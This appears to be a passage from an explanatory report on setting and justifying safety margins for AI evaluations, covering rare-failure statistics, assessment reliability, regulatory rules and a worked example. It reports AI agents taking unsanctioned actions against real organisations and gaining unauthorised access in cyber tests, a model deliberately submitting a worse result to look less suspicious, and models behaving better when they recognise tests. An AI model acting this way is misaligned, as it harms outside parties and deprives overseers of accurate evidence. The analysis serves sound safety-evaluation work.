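Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts and the unsafe version gives the same answer once in ten. A sample of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version will contain about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.00001. Their weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 answers gives the original's rate of one in a million. The evaluator has used 1,000 runs instead of millions. But the estimate will usually be too low if the original can fail in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

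An evaluator can also estimate the chance of a rare failure by splitting it into stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that uses a score for how close the model is to failure. It estimates the chance of reaching each higher score once the model has reached the one before, then multiplies these chances. If there were six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, the failure would have a one-in-a-million chance, and a few thousand runs could estimate all six. The method only works if the score rises gradually as the model approaches failure. A fault that appears only when a request contains one particular phrase may have no intermediate stages.

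The same paper proposes a method of scoring such estimates that can penalise an underestimate more than an overestimate, because missing a real failure usually does more harm than a false alarm. The method also handles estimates of exactly zero, which would otherwise have an infinite error on a logarithmic scale.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends this research to models whose inner workings the evaluator can't see. Its method found requests that made models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and estimated how often ordinary requests would do the same. The researchers applied it to ten open-weight models and two frontier models. The paper contrasts this method with a simulation by OpenAI that uses requests like those of real users. The simulation shows how common a behaviour is in realistic conditions, but it is less precise when the behaviour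 is very rare.

A developer could therefore test with realistic requests to find common failures and use these newer methods to find rare ones. The results from the newer methods still depend on the chosen distribution of requests, and a search for one behaviour reveals little about others. Resource consumption is also easy to measure, unlike deception.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The 3/n limit applies to independent runs, and agents can take many actions in each run. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an account of cyber tests in which agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs, and reviewers found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. AISI found no real-world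 harm from the actions.

If the runs are independent, the Wilson formula gives the following intervals for the share of runs with at least one such action.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 4.5% to 14.4% |

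The overall figure of 8.2% comes from an arbitrary mix of models, so a safety margin for any one model should use that model's row. The zero for the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer than Sol, because the intervals overlap almost completely.

Counting actions instead of runs would understate the uncertainty. A count of 19 independent events has a relative standard error of 1/√19, or 23%. But AISI describes the actions as a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained line of activity. Once an agent has started on such a course, each action makes the next more likely. The totals are consistent with one Mythos 5 run containing nine actions and the other eight runs containing one each. In that case, the standard error of the number of actions per run would be about 2.2 times as large as for independent actions.

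The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left material online that later agents found and used, and several runs shared a mistake in the instructions that made the task look impossible within its limits. If this dependence made the 122 runs equivalent to only 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%. AISI's account doesn't give enough information to estimate the equivalent number of independent runs, so the width of the interval in the table is a minimum.

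None of these intervals applies to ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

A count of failures also depends on how thorough the search for them is. Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. When a search finds no failures, the evaluator has to divide the upper limit on the failure rate by the search's detection rate, as with a judge, and should count only the transcripts that were searched.

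### When a model recognises the test

AISI isn't certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. A model that mistakes a real system for part of a test might behave worse than usual. For safety margins, the more worrying case is a model that behaves better because it knows someone is testing it.

Let a be the share of test runs that the model recognises as tests, and suppose that it never misbehaves in those. Failures can appear only in the other n × (1 − a) runs, so after a clean test the limit on its failure rate in ordinary use is

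3 / (n × (1 − a))

If the model recognises 99% of the runs as tests, three million clean runs show only that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If it recognises all of them, the test sets no upper limit on the failure rate, and adding runs does not help because the fault never appears in the measurements.

The evaluator also has to estimate a. One way is to count the runs in which the model mentions being tested, but this misses any runs in which it recognises the test without saying so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so. In the study, four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. In a July 2026 study of model failures, researchers at Anthropic chose their main examples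 from transcripts in which the model did not mention an evaluation, but they described this precaution as far from enough.

More realistic tests reduce a, but the evaluator may not know by how much. Methods for finding rare failures can make tests less realistic, since they often rely on unusual requests or an altered model. Monitoring real use provides far more data than a test can and gives the model no test to recognise, though the model may still detect the monitoring. From monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that the model was dishonest about overstepping its limits, or tried to make this harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its responses. That is fewer than two in a million, well below what a test of a few thousand runs could measure, but the estimate counts only what the monitoring system caught.

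### Assessment reliability

When the main doubt is whether a test could have exposed a fault at all, an evaluator needs to estimate its *assessment reliability*, the probability that it would detect a serious fault if the model had one. Let R be the reliability and s the probability of a serious fault before the test. If a sound model always passes, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault after a clean result:

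P(fault | clean) = s × (1 − R) / [s × (1 − R) + (1 − s)]

A clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − R. The following figures start from a 5% probability of a fault.

| Reliability of the assessment | Probability of a serious fault after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

If the prior probability of a serious fault is 5%, a clean result from a test with 90% reliability reduces it almost tenfold. At 30% reliability, a clean result removes little more than a quarter of the risk, and most of the confidence that there is no fault comes from the prior. With a 20% prior, a clean result at 30% reliability would leave a 15% probability of a fault. A developer who starts from 5% and would accept 1% needs a reliability of about 81%.

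Rarity and concealment both reduce R. Suppose a faulty model has a probability h of recognising every test run and hiding the fault throughout, and otherwise shows it in a share p of runs. Then

R = (1 − h) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The second factor approaches 1 as the number of runs increases. When h is zero, R reaches 95% at p = 3/n, the same limit as for a clean test. When h is 70%, R can't exceed 30% however many runs there are, and the probability of a fault stays at 3.6% or more.

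Adding another assessment helps if it would catch faults that the first one misses. Two independent assessments that each catch 30% of faults would together miss 49%, and the probability of a fault after two clean results would be 2.5%. But if both miss a fault because the model recognises them as tests, the second adds nothing. Evidence of a different kind, such as records of real use, is therefore usually more useful than a second set of similar tests.

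Assuming that a sound model always passes makes clean results look slightly more reassuring than they are. If a sound model passed only 80% of the time, the probability of a fault after a clean result at 90% reliability would be 0.65% instead of 0.5%. A larger problem arises if a developer retrains the model after each failed test until it passes, because retraining may teach the model to hide the fault from that test. The test would then be less reliable on the final model than it was on the earlier models used to measure its reliability.

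### Anthropic's evidence for Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can measure how reliable its audits are by training models to have faults and checking whether its auditors find them. These models are called *model organisms*. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, reports four of these exercises. The audits found the faulty models in the first three but missed the one in the most recent. That model put flaws into code only after it had worked in several sessions with the same memory file.

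Three successes in four exercises give a Wilson interval of about 30% to 95% for the detection rate. A clean audit could therefore lower a 5% prior probability of a fault to anywhere from 3.6% to 0.2%. This range assumes that the four exercises are a random sample of the faults a model might have, which they aren't. Only one of the three earlier exercises used a fault that Anthropic had worked hard to make difficult to find. In other research, its automated audit found seven of ten deliberately introduced quirks without human help.

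Anthropic considers the audit's failure to detect the model's fault consistent with its view that an audit may miss behaviour that is rare or absent in the audit and in trial use. It says the fault would not have caused harm in the company's current use, because the conditions that trigger it don't occur there, and that its monitoring system did detect the behaviour. The miss therefore mattered less to the risk at the time, but Anthropic acknowledges that a new tool could change how staff use the model and expose a fault of this kind.

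An audit's reliability also depends on how widespread the fault is. Anthropic calls misalignment *coherent* if the model pursues the same unwanted goal in most situations, and *context-dependent* if only particular situations bring it out. An audit has many chances to find coherent misalignment unless the model conceals it, but might never encounter context-dependent misalignment, even if the model doesn't try to hide it. A single value of R doesn't reflect this difference, so an evaluator would do better to estimate R separately for each type.

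Anthropic relies on several kinds of evidence that Mythos Preview's good behaviour was not just a result of recognising tests. The main evidence is monitored use by Anthropic's own staff, which covers ordinary work well but unusual or hostile situations less well. Researchers also suppressed the internal activity they associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

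The small change is reassuring only if suppression works, and Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a hidden fault. It also did not use the technique in its most realistic tests. The company still judged there to be a low risk that evaluation awareness had undermined its conclusions.

It then considered three explanations for the absence of evidence of dangerous goals:

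- The model has no unknown tendency that would increase the risk.
- It has such a tendency and deliberately hid it.
- It has such a tendency, but the assessment did not bring it out often or clearly enough for anyone to notice.

Anthropic thought the first explanation significantly more likely than the other two combined, and had "moderate confidence" in it. It did not express that confidence as a probability or give a figure for reliability.

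The case against deliberate hiding rests on tests of whether Mythos Preview can keep secrets, reason without revealing its thoughts and carry out a hidden task. In Anthropic's view, it did these things too unreliably to deceive every part of the assessment. A model that wanted to look harmless could fail these tests on purpose, but Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because results on hidden tasks improved at a plausible rate from one model to the next, a trend Mythos Preview would have had to imitate. But its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, did better on two of the tests, and in one transcript from another test, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious.

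Part of the prior comes from earlier models, in which Anthropic had seen no sign of dangerous coherent goals after long use. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way, but gave this argument less weight than before because the new model was much more capable. When METR and an internal team reviewed an earlier risk report in October 2025, Anthropic wrote that both endorsed its estimate of the risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence.

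Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk from Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Four months later, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's next assessment.

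## How safety margins are set and justified in practice

Anthropic judges risk in words, as "very low" or "low", and does not quantify how far the estimated risk is from an unacceptable one. European rules also let a developer state its safety margin in words, provided it explains the judgement to a regulator.

### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies may also show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, including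 the power to request information, obtain access to a model and order its recall.

A company that signs the Code must divide each systemic risk into measurable *tiers*, defined by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that its model has not reached. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the company then compares its risk estimates with criteria it has fixed in advance. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a safety margin in that comparison. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk, the company's assessment and its safeguards.

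For the sources of risk, the Code's example is "capability improvements after the time of assessment", which is the allowance for later change. The Code also requires the company to estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it has now, and to describe how it plans to develop the current model over the next six months. A regulator can compare the allowance with this estimate and plan.

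The Code gives two examples of uncertainty in the assessment: weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can know this historical accuracy only if it has checked its old assessments. The examples do not include random error, but a small number of test runs is a limitation of an assessment.

If a risk estimate relies on safeguards, the safety margin has to allow for their failure. People may get around safeguards or switch them off, and a model may subvert them. For example, if the estimate assumes that a filter blocks most harmful answers, the margin has to cover the possibility that it blocks fewer. An evaluator who compares a raw test result with a threshold doesn't need this allowance.

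The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer. It sets no confidence level and no method of combining the allowances. The tiers must be measurable, but the risk estimates may be in words, and the Code gives a score of "moderate" as an example. If a company rates a risk as moderate and would find a high risk unacceptable, the margin is one step, and nobody can tell whether that step is large enough to cover the allowances.

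Companies have this freedom because a single figure would suit few risks, as the tests for cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation use different scales, and because the drafters regarded the methods as still developing. Instead of setting a figure, the drafters required each company to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report must justify the company's decision and give details of the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

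The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show what a test was like, but they are a poor check on a failure rate. If a model misbehaves in 10% of its outputs, five random samples will include no misbehaviour 59% of the time.

### From a compute buffer to a written argument

Some developers set numerical margins in their early rules. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic designed its warning tests to trigger below the capability level it was worried about. It aimed for a gap of a sixfold increase in *effective compute*, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic planned to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase. A model just below the warning level at one test would therefore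 still be below the dangerous level at the next, by a factor of 1.5 (6/4) in effective compute.

This buffer was easy to check, because a developer knows how much computation it has used. But it assumed that capability grows steadily with compute and that the tests had drawn out what the model could already do. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, improved greatly on buffer-overflow exploits without any more training. Anthropic also planned to retest every three months to catch improvements from better tools and fine-tuning.

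Google DeepMind adopted a similar rule in May 2024. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, with a safety buffer to cover the time between tests. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework instead uses an *alert threshold*, a test result which signals that a model may reach a critical level of capability before the next tests. The threshold can be a number, but someone has to judge how far below the critical level to set it.

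Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes the new version's main principles as flexibility and a "strong argument". Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and senior executives and the board can veto large advances in capability. Because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, thezvi reads it as depending on trust in the company. One advantage of the Risk Reports over the compute buffer is that they are meant to review past decisions, which could show whether earlier margins were wide enough.

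One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe and pervasive misalignment which Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Four narrower arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. Each argument supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

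Whether four such arguments justify "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose the probability of such a fault would be 20% without them, and each argument alone would divide the odds by three. If the arguments are independent, together they divide the odds by 81, and the probability falls to 0.3%. If they all rely on the same evidence, the odds fall only threefold, and the probability is still 7.7%. The words "very unlikely" don't show which assumption was made. The same assumption determines whether errors are combined as the root of the sum of their squares, which treats them as independent, or simply added.

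In the same report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold changes the margin even if the model stays the same, so the new threshold needs its own justification.

### OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the EU Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. It commits the company to "appropriate safety margins" and gives the example that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This places the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold, much as a statistical test can assume a model is unsafe until the results show otherwise.

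Unlike the statistical test, which has a stated error rate, OpenAI's rule doesn't specify how sure the company must be before it rules out a capability. OpenAI also treats a single round of elicitation as a lower limit on what a model can do. Taken strictly, a lower limit can never rule out a higher capability, so the company needs other evidence, such as expert opinion and outside tests, and makes a "holistic judgment" based on all of it.

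A model can still be released after crossing a threshold, which makes it easier to be cautious. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk before deployment, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could create new routes. If OpenAI wrongly places a model at High, it adds safeguards the model didn't need. But the margin then depends on what counts as "sufficiently" minimising the risk, which the framework doesn't quantify. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends what is sufficient, other leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

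OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition quantifies the harm but doesn't set how probable such an incident would have to be for the risk to be unacceptable.

| Rule | How it provides a margin | Number or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Warning tests trigger a sixfold increase in effective compute early | Number |
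| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A buffer covers the time between tests | Number for the interval, judgement for the buffer |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An alert threshold comes before each critical level | Judgement, which may produce a test score |
| EU Code, 2025 | The developer chooses an "appropriate" margin and justifies it | Judgement |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A Risk Report argues that the risk is acceptable | Judgement |
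| OpenAI, 2026 | A threshold counts as crossed if OpenAI can't rule it out | Judgement |

### The evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in November 2026

Both companies published accounts of their safety evidence in November. On the 13th, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists three priorities from the post: decide what to measure before testing, check AI judges against human experts, and report statistical uncertainty. These steps would make the estimate and its random error more reliable, but they don't determine how far below a threshold the result should be.

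Anthropic also advises developers to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. Otherwise a developer could widen its apparent safety margin by training a model to refuse almost everything. Anthropic also counts a plain refusal as a failure in a conversation about suicide.

Anthropic also wants tests to cover whole conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually. According to Business Standard, it fails a model that gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation. If a model had an independent 2% chance of failing at each message, it would fail 9.6% of five-message conversations. Its failure rate would be three percentage points below a 5% threshold if the company counted messages, but above the threshold if it counted conversations. The chance of failure may also rise as a conversation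 goes on, so the company has to test whole conversations instead of calculating the rate from single messages.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described changes made since the company's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's standards.

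OpenAI also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines also proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests and set numerical thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For example, a threshold could stop a developer from relying on a set of tests if the model recognised more than 20% of them.

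A developer that follows the two companies' November recommendations will have better evidence, but will still have to explain why a particular distance from the threshold is enough, because neither set includes a formula for the margin.

### Past errors as a justification

A developer can base its margin on how far its assessments of earlier models understated the risk. It measures this for each model by comparing the assessment made before release with what it learned later. The difference includes both random and systematic errors, and the developer doesn't need to know what caused them.

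Suppose the developer has n past errors, and the next one is exchangeable with them. Each of the n + 1 errors is then equally likely to be the largest, so if there are no ties,

chance that the next error is larger than all the earlier ones = 1/(n + 1)

A margin as wide as the largest error in four past assessments will be too narrow for the next assessment one time in five. With 19 past assessments, the chance falls to one in twenty. Few developers have assessed that many comparable models, and some past errors will be missing from the record because nobody discovered the fault.

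A record with no known faults supports only a modest conclusion about the next model. If every fault rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at first, then after k sound models the chance that the next one has a fault is 1/(k + 2), or about 8% after ten models. Anthropic likewise claims only that experience with earlier models makes severe misalignment "unlikely".

Exchangeability is also doubtful when each model is more capable than the last. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. A newer model may detect that a test is artificial when an older model did not.

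Past comparisons between tests and real use can correct assumptions about the direction of the error. OpenAI studied models prone to *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone will evaluate them, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Evaluators usually worry about the opposite, that such models behave better in tests. An allowance for evaluation awareness would have widened a margin that was already too wide for that behaviour. The result may not apply to other behaviours or to a model that is trying to hide something. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, which supports comparing a new model with one already in use.

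### Statistical limits and limits that hold in every case

An upper limit from a statistical test is the clearest justification for a margin because it comes with an error rate, but it accounts only for sampling error.

A further difficulty is that developers' thresholds can describe abilities that no test measures directly. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. OpenAI therefore uses substitute tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached the tier. A statistical limit can show that a model's score is safely below the chosen score, but more runs of the same test can't show whether the chosen score corresponds to the dangerous ability.

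A developer could avoid estimating a model's behaviour by finding a limit that holds whatever the model does. Proofs about a network's internal workings would provide one, but so far they give useful guarantees only for very small models. Containment is more practical. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes and behind network barriers that cut off the whole cluster. If the barriers hold, a model in training can't attack an outside company.

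A guarantee based on containment depends on the barriers. OpenAI tests them by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, but a failed attempt shows only that those models did not find a way out on that occasion. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Containment also covers less once a model is released, since customers want it to use the internet and their own files, so it can justify a narrow allowance for behaviour during training but not during public use.

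### Safety factors and unknown causes

Engineers have long set safety margins with a simple ratio. If a beam will carry at most 10 tonnes, they may design it to hold 20. The ratio, here 2, is called the *safety factor*. They usually base it on convention and on experience of which structures have failed.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who studies risk, argues that such factors protect against more than a probability calculation can. He lists five sources of failure:

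- loads heavier than the engineer expected
- materials weaker than expected
- a faulty theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for example in the design

Engineers can often estimate probabilities for loads and materials from measurements. They rarely have a basis for estimating the other three, so they tend to leave those out of the calculation and treat the result as complete. A beam with twice the necessary strength has some protection against all five.

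A safety margin that allows only for listed errors leaves no room for an error that nobody has listed. This is the best argument for making an AI safety margin larger than the evaluator's calculated allowances require.

Safety margins protect against unknown problems less well in AI models than in beams. Many unknown causes of collapse increase the load on a beam or reduce its strength, so extra strength helps against them. An unknown fault in an AI model may have nothing to do with the quantity the evaluator measured. Suppose a company releases a model only if its score on cyberattack tests is less than half the dangerous level. This margin gives some protection against weak elicitation, later improvements and scoring mistakes, because each can leave the model closer to the dangerous level than its score indicates. It gives almost no protection against a model that deletes its users' files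 for an unrelated reason.

A safety factor also needs a quantity that can be multiplied, such as a failure rate or a time horizon, rather than a rating such as "moderate". Engineers can learn whether a factor of 2 is enough from the many structures that have collapsed or survived, whereas AI developers have few known failures to study. Anthropic's sixfold compute buffer was a conventional safety factor, with no record of AI disasters from which to derive it.

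A safety factor chosen by convention is a reasonable addition to the margin, but a weak justification for it on its own. Restricting what the model can do protects better than a wider margin against faults unrelated to the measured quantity. For example, a model without permission to delete files can't delete them for any reason, as long as the restriction works.

### Declare and Justify

Each of these justifications depends on an assumption, such as that future errors will resemble past ones or that the barriers will hold. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to state the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them. A developer would have to stop development if the evaluations showed unacceptable danger or if it couldn't adequately justify an assumption.

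Barnett and Thiergart identify assumptions that most evaluations of existing models share. The developer must have thought of all the important ways the model could cause harm. Its test tasks must be good substitutes for the dangerous ones, so that a model that fails the former would also fail the latter. The elicitation must have drawn out the model's full ability. If the developer also wants to show that its next model will be safe, it has to assume that precursors will give enough warning of each dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well.

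A stated assumption is easier to challenge than one hidden in a word such as "unlikely". An outside expert who cannot say whether a risk is low may still be able to show that a better harness doubles a model's score. That would refute the developer's assumption about elicitation, and the developer would know which part of its margin to change.

Developers already declare some of their assumptions. The EU Code requires them to explain their assumptions about how people will use a model, and to say when their justification would no longer hold. Anthropic's August report lists limitations that are in effect declared assumptions, including that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports another of these limitations, that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers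 think.

Anthropic states these doubts and still concludes that the risk is low. Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, a regulator would have to decide whether the remaining justification was adequate and stop the work if it was not, so someone has to set a standard of adequacy. No current model could meet a standard of proof, because nobody can prove that elicitation was complete, but developers could meet a standard that required only a plausible explanation through careful writing.

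A workable standard would let the regulator accept an unproven assumption if the developer measured what would happen if it were false and allowed for that in the safety margin. For example, a developer that can't prove its tests elicited the model's full capability could report how much a second team improved the score, and add an allowance at least that large. This method still misses assumptions the developer has made without noticing, which is a reason to have outsiders look for them.

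### A model justification

Suppose a company plans to sell an AI agent that does office work. It has built 100 tasks that tempt the agent to exceed its permissions, and it will accept violations that its monitor fails to stop in at most 3% of runs. An AI judge flags violations in 5% of 1,000 test runs. Human reviewers find that the judge understates the rate by two percentage points, so the corrected rate is 7%. The monitor stops nine in ten staged violations, so the company estimates that violations would go unstopped in 0.7% of runs.

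The threshold is about 4.3 times the estimate. To justify releasing the agent, the company has to show that its allowances, multiplied together, come to less than that. All figures here are invented for illustration.

| Uncertainty | Evidence | Allowance | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited tasks, runs and human scoring | Upper limit of 9.7% on the corrected rate of 7% | × 1.39 | More tasks and more human scoring |
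| Recognition of the test | The agent mentions being tested in 20% of runs | × 1.25 | Tests made from real office work |
| Weak elicitation | The largest increase when a second team retested four earlier agents | × 1.5 | A second team's work on this agent |
| Changes after the test | The largest increase caused by an earlier update | × 1.3 | A new test before each update |
| Violations the monitor misses | The monitor missed 10 of 100 staged violations, an upper limit of 16% | × 1.6 | More staged violations |
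| Causes nobody has listed | None | No figure; the agent may take only actions that staff can undo | A long period of monitored use |

The factor of 1.25 is 1/0.8, on the assumption that the agent misbehaves only in the 80% of runs where it doesn't mention being tested.

The allowances multiply to 5.4, which raises the estimate from 0.7% to 3.8%, so the agent doesn't meet the 3% threshold. The sampling errors in the failure rate and in the monitor's record are independent, so the company could instead combine those two allowances by taking the root sum of squares of their logarithms. The estimate would then be 3.03%, still just above the threshold.

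The company can use the table to see where further work would help. Staged violations are easy to produce, so it could test the monitor on 1,000 of them instead of 100. If the monitor again missed 10%, the upper limit on its miss rate would fall from 16% to 11.7% and the allowance from 1.6 to 1.17. Even with all the allowances multiplied together, the total would be 2.8%, and the agent would pass. If the monitor missed 15% of the larger set, the estimate would rise and the agent would fail by more than before.

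Some rows have better evidence than others. The allowance for elicitation is based on only four earlier agents, so even if this agent resembles them, there is a one-in-five chance that the real effect is larger. The company might prefer to spend its money on elicitation, although a second team could find that the agent's failure rate is higher than previously thought. The allowance for the monitor assumes that it catches real violations as often as staged ones. If the agent's most harmful violations are also the hardest to notice, the company will have to test the agent and the monitor together, because separate tests would miss the connection.

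The company should also record what would invalidate each row. If the agent begins to mention testing in 40% of runs, the factor of 1.25 rises to 1.67, and the company has to redo the calculation. If a customer asks to let the agent make payments that staff can't reverse, granting the request wouldn't change the test results, but it would remove the company's only protection against causes that nobody has listed.
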